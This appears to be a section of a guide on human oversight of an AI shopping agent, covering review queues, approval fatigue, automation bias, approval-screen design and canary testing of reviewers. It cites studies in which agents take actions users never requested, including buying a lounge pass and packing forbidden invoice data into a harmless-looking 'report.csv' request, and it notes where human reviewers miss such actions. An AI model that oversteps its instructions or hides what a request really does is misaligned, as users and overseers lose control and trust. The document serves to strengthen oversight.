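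Two minutes per item may be optimistic. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that speed, 140 items would take 10.5 hours.

At £18 an hour, a two-minute review costs 60p in wages, which may still be affordable. Under the earlier rule for a second check, with the same error costs, the review is worthwhile if the chance of a bad item is between 2.5% and 90%. But that range leaves out the wait and applies only if the reviewer is always right.

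The wait depends on how busy the reviewer is. If items arrive at random, review times also vary, and one reviewer handles them in order, the average time from arrival to verdict is about

1 / (s − a) hours

where s is the number of items the reviewer can finish per hour and a is the number that arrive. At two minutes each, s is 30. If the 140 items arrive over eight hours, a is 17.5 and the average wait is 4.8 minutes. If a rises to 27, the wait is 20 minutes, even though the reviewer can still keep up. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing.

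The shop should therefore reserve live review for cases where a mistake would be serious and a person can find better evidence. These include safety claims, expensive items from unknown sellers and conflicting records. If a tenth of the held items qualify, review time falls to 28 minutes per 1,000 items. The gate can remove or reword the other held items automatically.

Staff can do other reviews outside the conversation. They can examine a new seller's listing before the agent may recommend it, so one decision applies to every later shopper. Yang and colleagues designed GuardAgent, which detects manipulated listings, to give written reasons that staff can audit. If the gate keeps rejecting "Haldon Trek", a reviewer can record it as a valid short name for pair B. Staff can also label the samples of accepted and rejected items that the shop uses to measure the gate.

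### What the user sees while waiting

The agent should send the items that have passed without waiting for the others. It should mention a pending item only if the shopper asked about it or needs the answer. For example, it could write:

> Pair A fits your budget and can arrive by Friday. I've asked our staff whether it contains latex, and I'll message you by 3 pm. Please don't rely on it being latex-free until then.

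The message shouldn't name a boot whose existence is still in doubt.

Every request to staff needs a deadline and a default outcome, which should never be approval. For example, if nobody answers by a 3 pm deadline, the agent should tell the shopper that it couldn't confirm the claim. The system can put the requests with the nearest deadlines first and drop those whose shoppers have left. When staff answer, the gate should check price and stock again.

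### Too many prompts

People who have to approve many actions may stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

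Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. According to the software vendor Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, since people missed most of them even early on. Anthropic published the results in support of its classifier, however, and judging a command is different from judging a boot.

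According to the same account, users reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A shop could therefore ask users to approve the whole basket at once, with each item's price and return terms shown, instead of approving each item separately.

Some people respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval.

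Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven actions, and about a third of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

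Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People may have wanted some of these actions, since most people in every group were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm the flight. But a shop shouldn't assume that a customer who chooses "ask me first" will examine each request carefully.

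*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of items, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a bad item falls by two percentage points per item until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50 items, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, and 22% got through when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 72%.

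A reviewer with the same capacity who checked the shop's 140 held items in one session would miss about 40% of the bad ones. Turan assumed how reviewers tire instead of measuring it in people, so the result is a reason to limit sessions and test reviewers, but it doesn't predict how many bad items a real reviewer would miss.

### Agreeing out of habit

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to the paper, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. A shop therefore shouldn't loosen its confirmation gate just because customers or staff nearly always click "approve".

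People may also check less than they say they do. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. Some who said they checked everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. One participant relied heavily on the model's accuracy for everyday questions and purchasing decisions, the kinds of task a shop's agent would handle.

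Professional reviewers miss errors too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which twenty doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical information service epocrates, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

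This tendency to rely too heavily on automated output is called automation bias. It seems weaker when people make their own judgment first, as they did in two other experiments:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.
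- In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials. Cadets at the United States Military Academy did so in 3.9%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the doctors' results, because the tasks differ and the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right. But they fit the recommendation in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) that reviewers should record their own view before they see the AI's. For example, a staff reviewer could decide whether pair D's record supports "waterproof" before seeing the gate's verdict.

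### What an approval screen should show

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can't catch what it leaves out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file and what the user prohibited.

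The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions using four versions of the approval screen. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
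| The same facts, organised around the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The better screens also led people to reject slightly more good requests. If 5% of 1,000 items were bad and rejection rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the organised version would stop about 15 more bad items and 55 more good ones. The change would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad item did at least 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The rates might well change, though, because reviewers who rarely see a bad item may become less suspicious.

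For the outdoor shop, the screen should show:

- **The request:** the shopper's own words, including the budget and other limits.
- **The item:** its title, seller, size, price and delivery date, taken from the live records.
- **The doubt:** the claim in question, the evidence for and against it, and any missing information.
- **The result of approving:** for example, "This will charge £110 to your card, and you can't return the boots."
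- **The choices:** approve, reject or "I can't tell", all equally easy to select.

Approving and correcting an item should take equal effort, because people may leave an error alone if fixing it is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when doing so took extra work.

The shopper needs a shorter version than the staff reviewer, but both should be able to open the original record. As in Sfiris's design, an approval should lapse if the price, the seller or any other detail on the screen changes.

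### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The shop can measure how well its reviewers work by adding known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, to their queue. For the boots, the canaries could include an invented model with a plausible name, a price for the wrong size, or a waterproof claim supported only by a review of a different version. The shop should also add correct items, such as pair B under its short name, to find reviewers who reject too much.

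A program must keep planted items away from shoppers even if a reviewer approves them. The items should look like ordinary work, and the shop should change them often so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

A few tests aren't enough to judge one reviewer. If a reviewer catches 17 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 62% to 97%. If they catch 85 of 100, the range narrows to about 77% to 91%. Planting seven errors a day would provide 140 tests in 20 working days and, at two minutes each, add 14 minutes to the reviewer's daily work.

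Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses errors a break, a different task or more training. The shop should also recheck real items that the reviewer approved around the same time. Other warning signs are reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers who no longer ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher.

This monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, and a manager could misuse it to rank staff. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests and how the shop uses the results. They also shouldn't have sales or speed targets, which would reward them for approving doubtful items.
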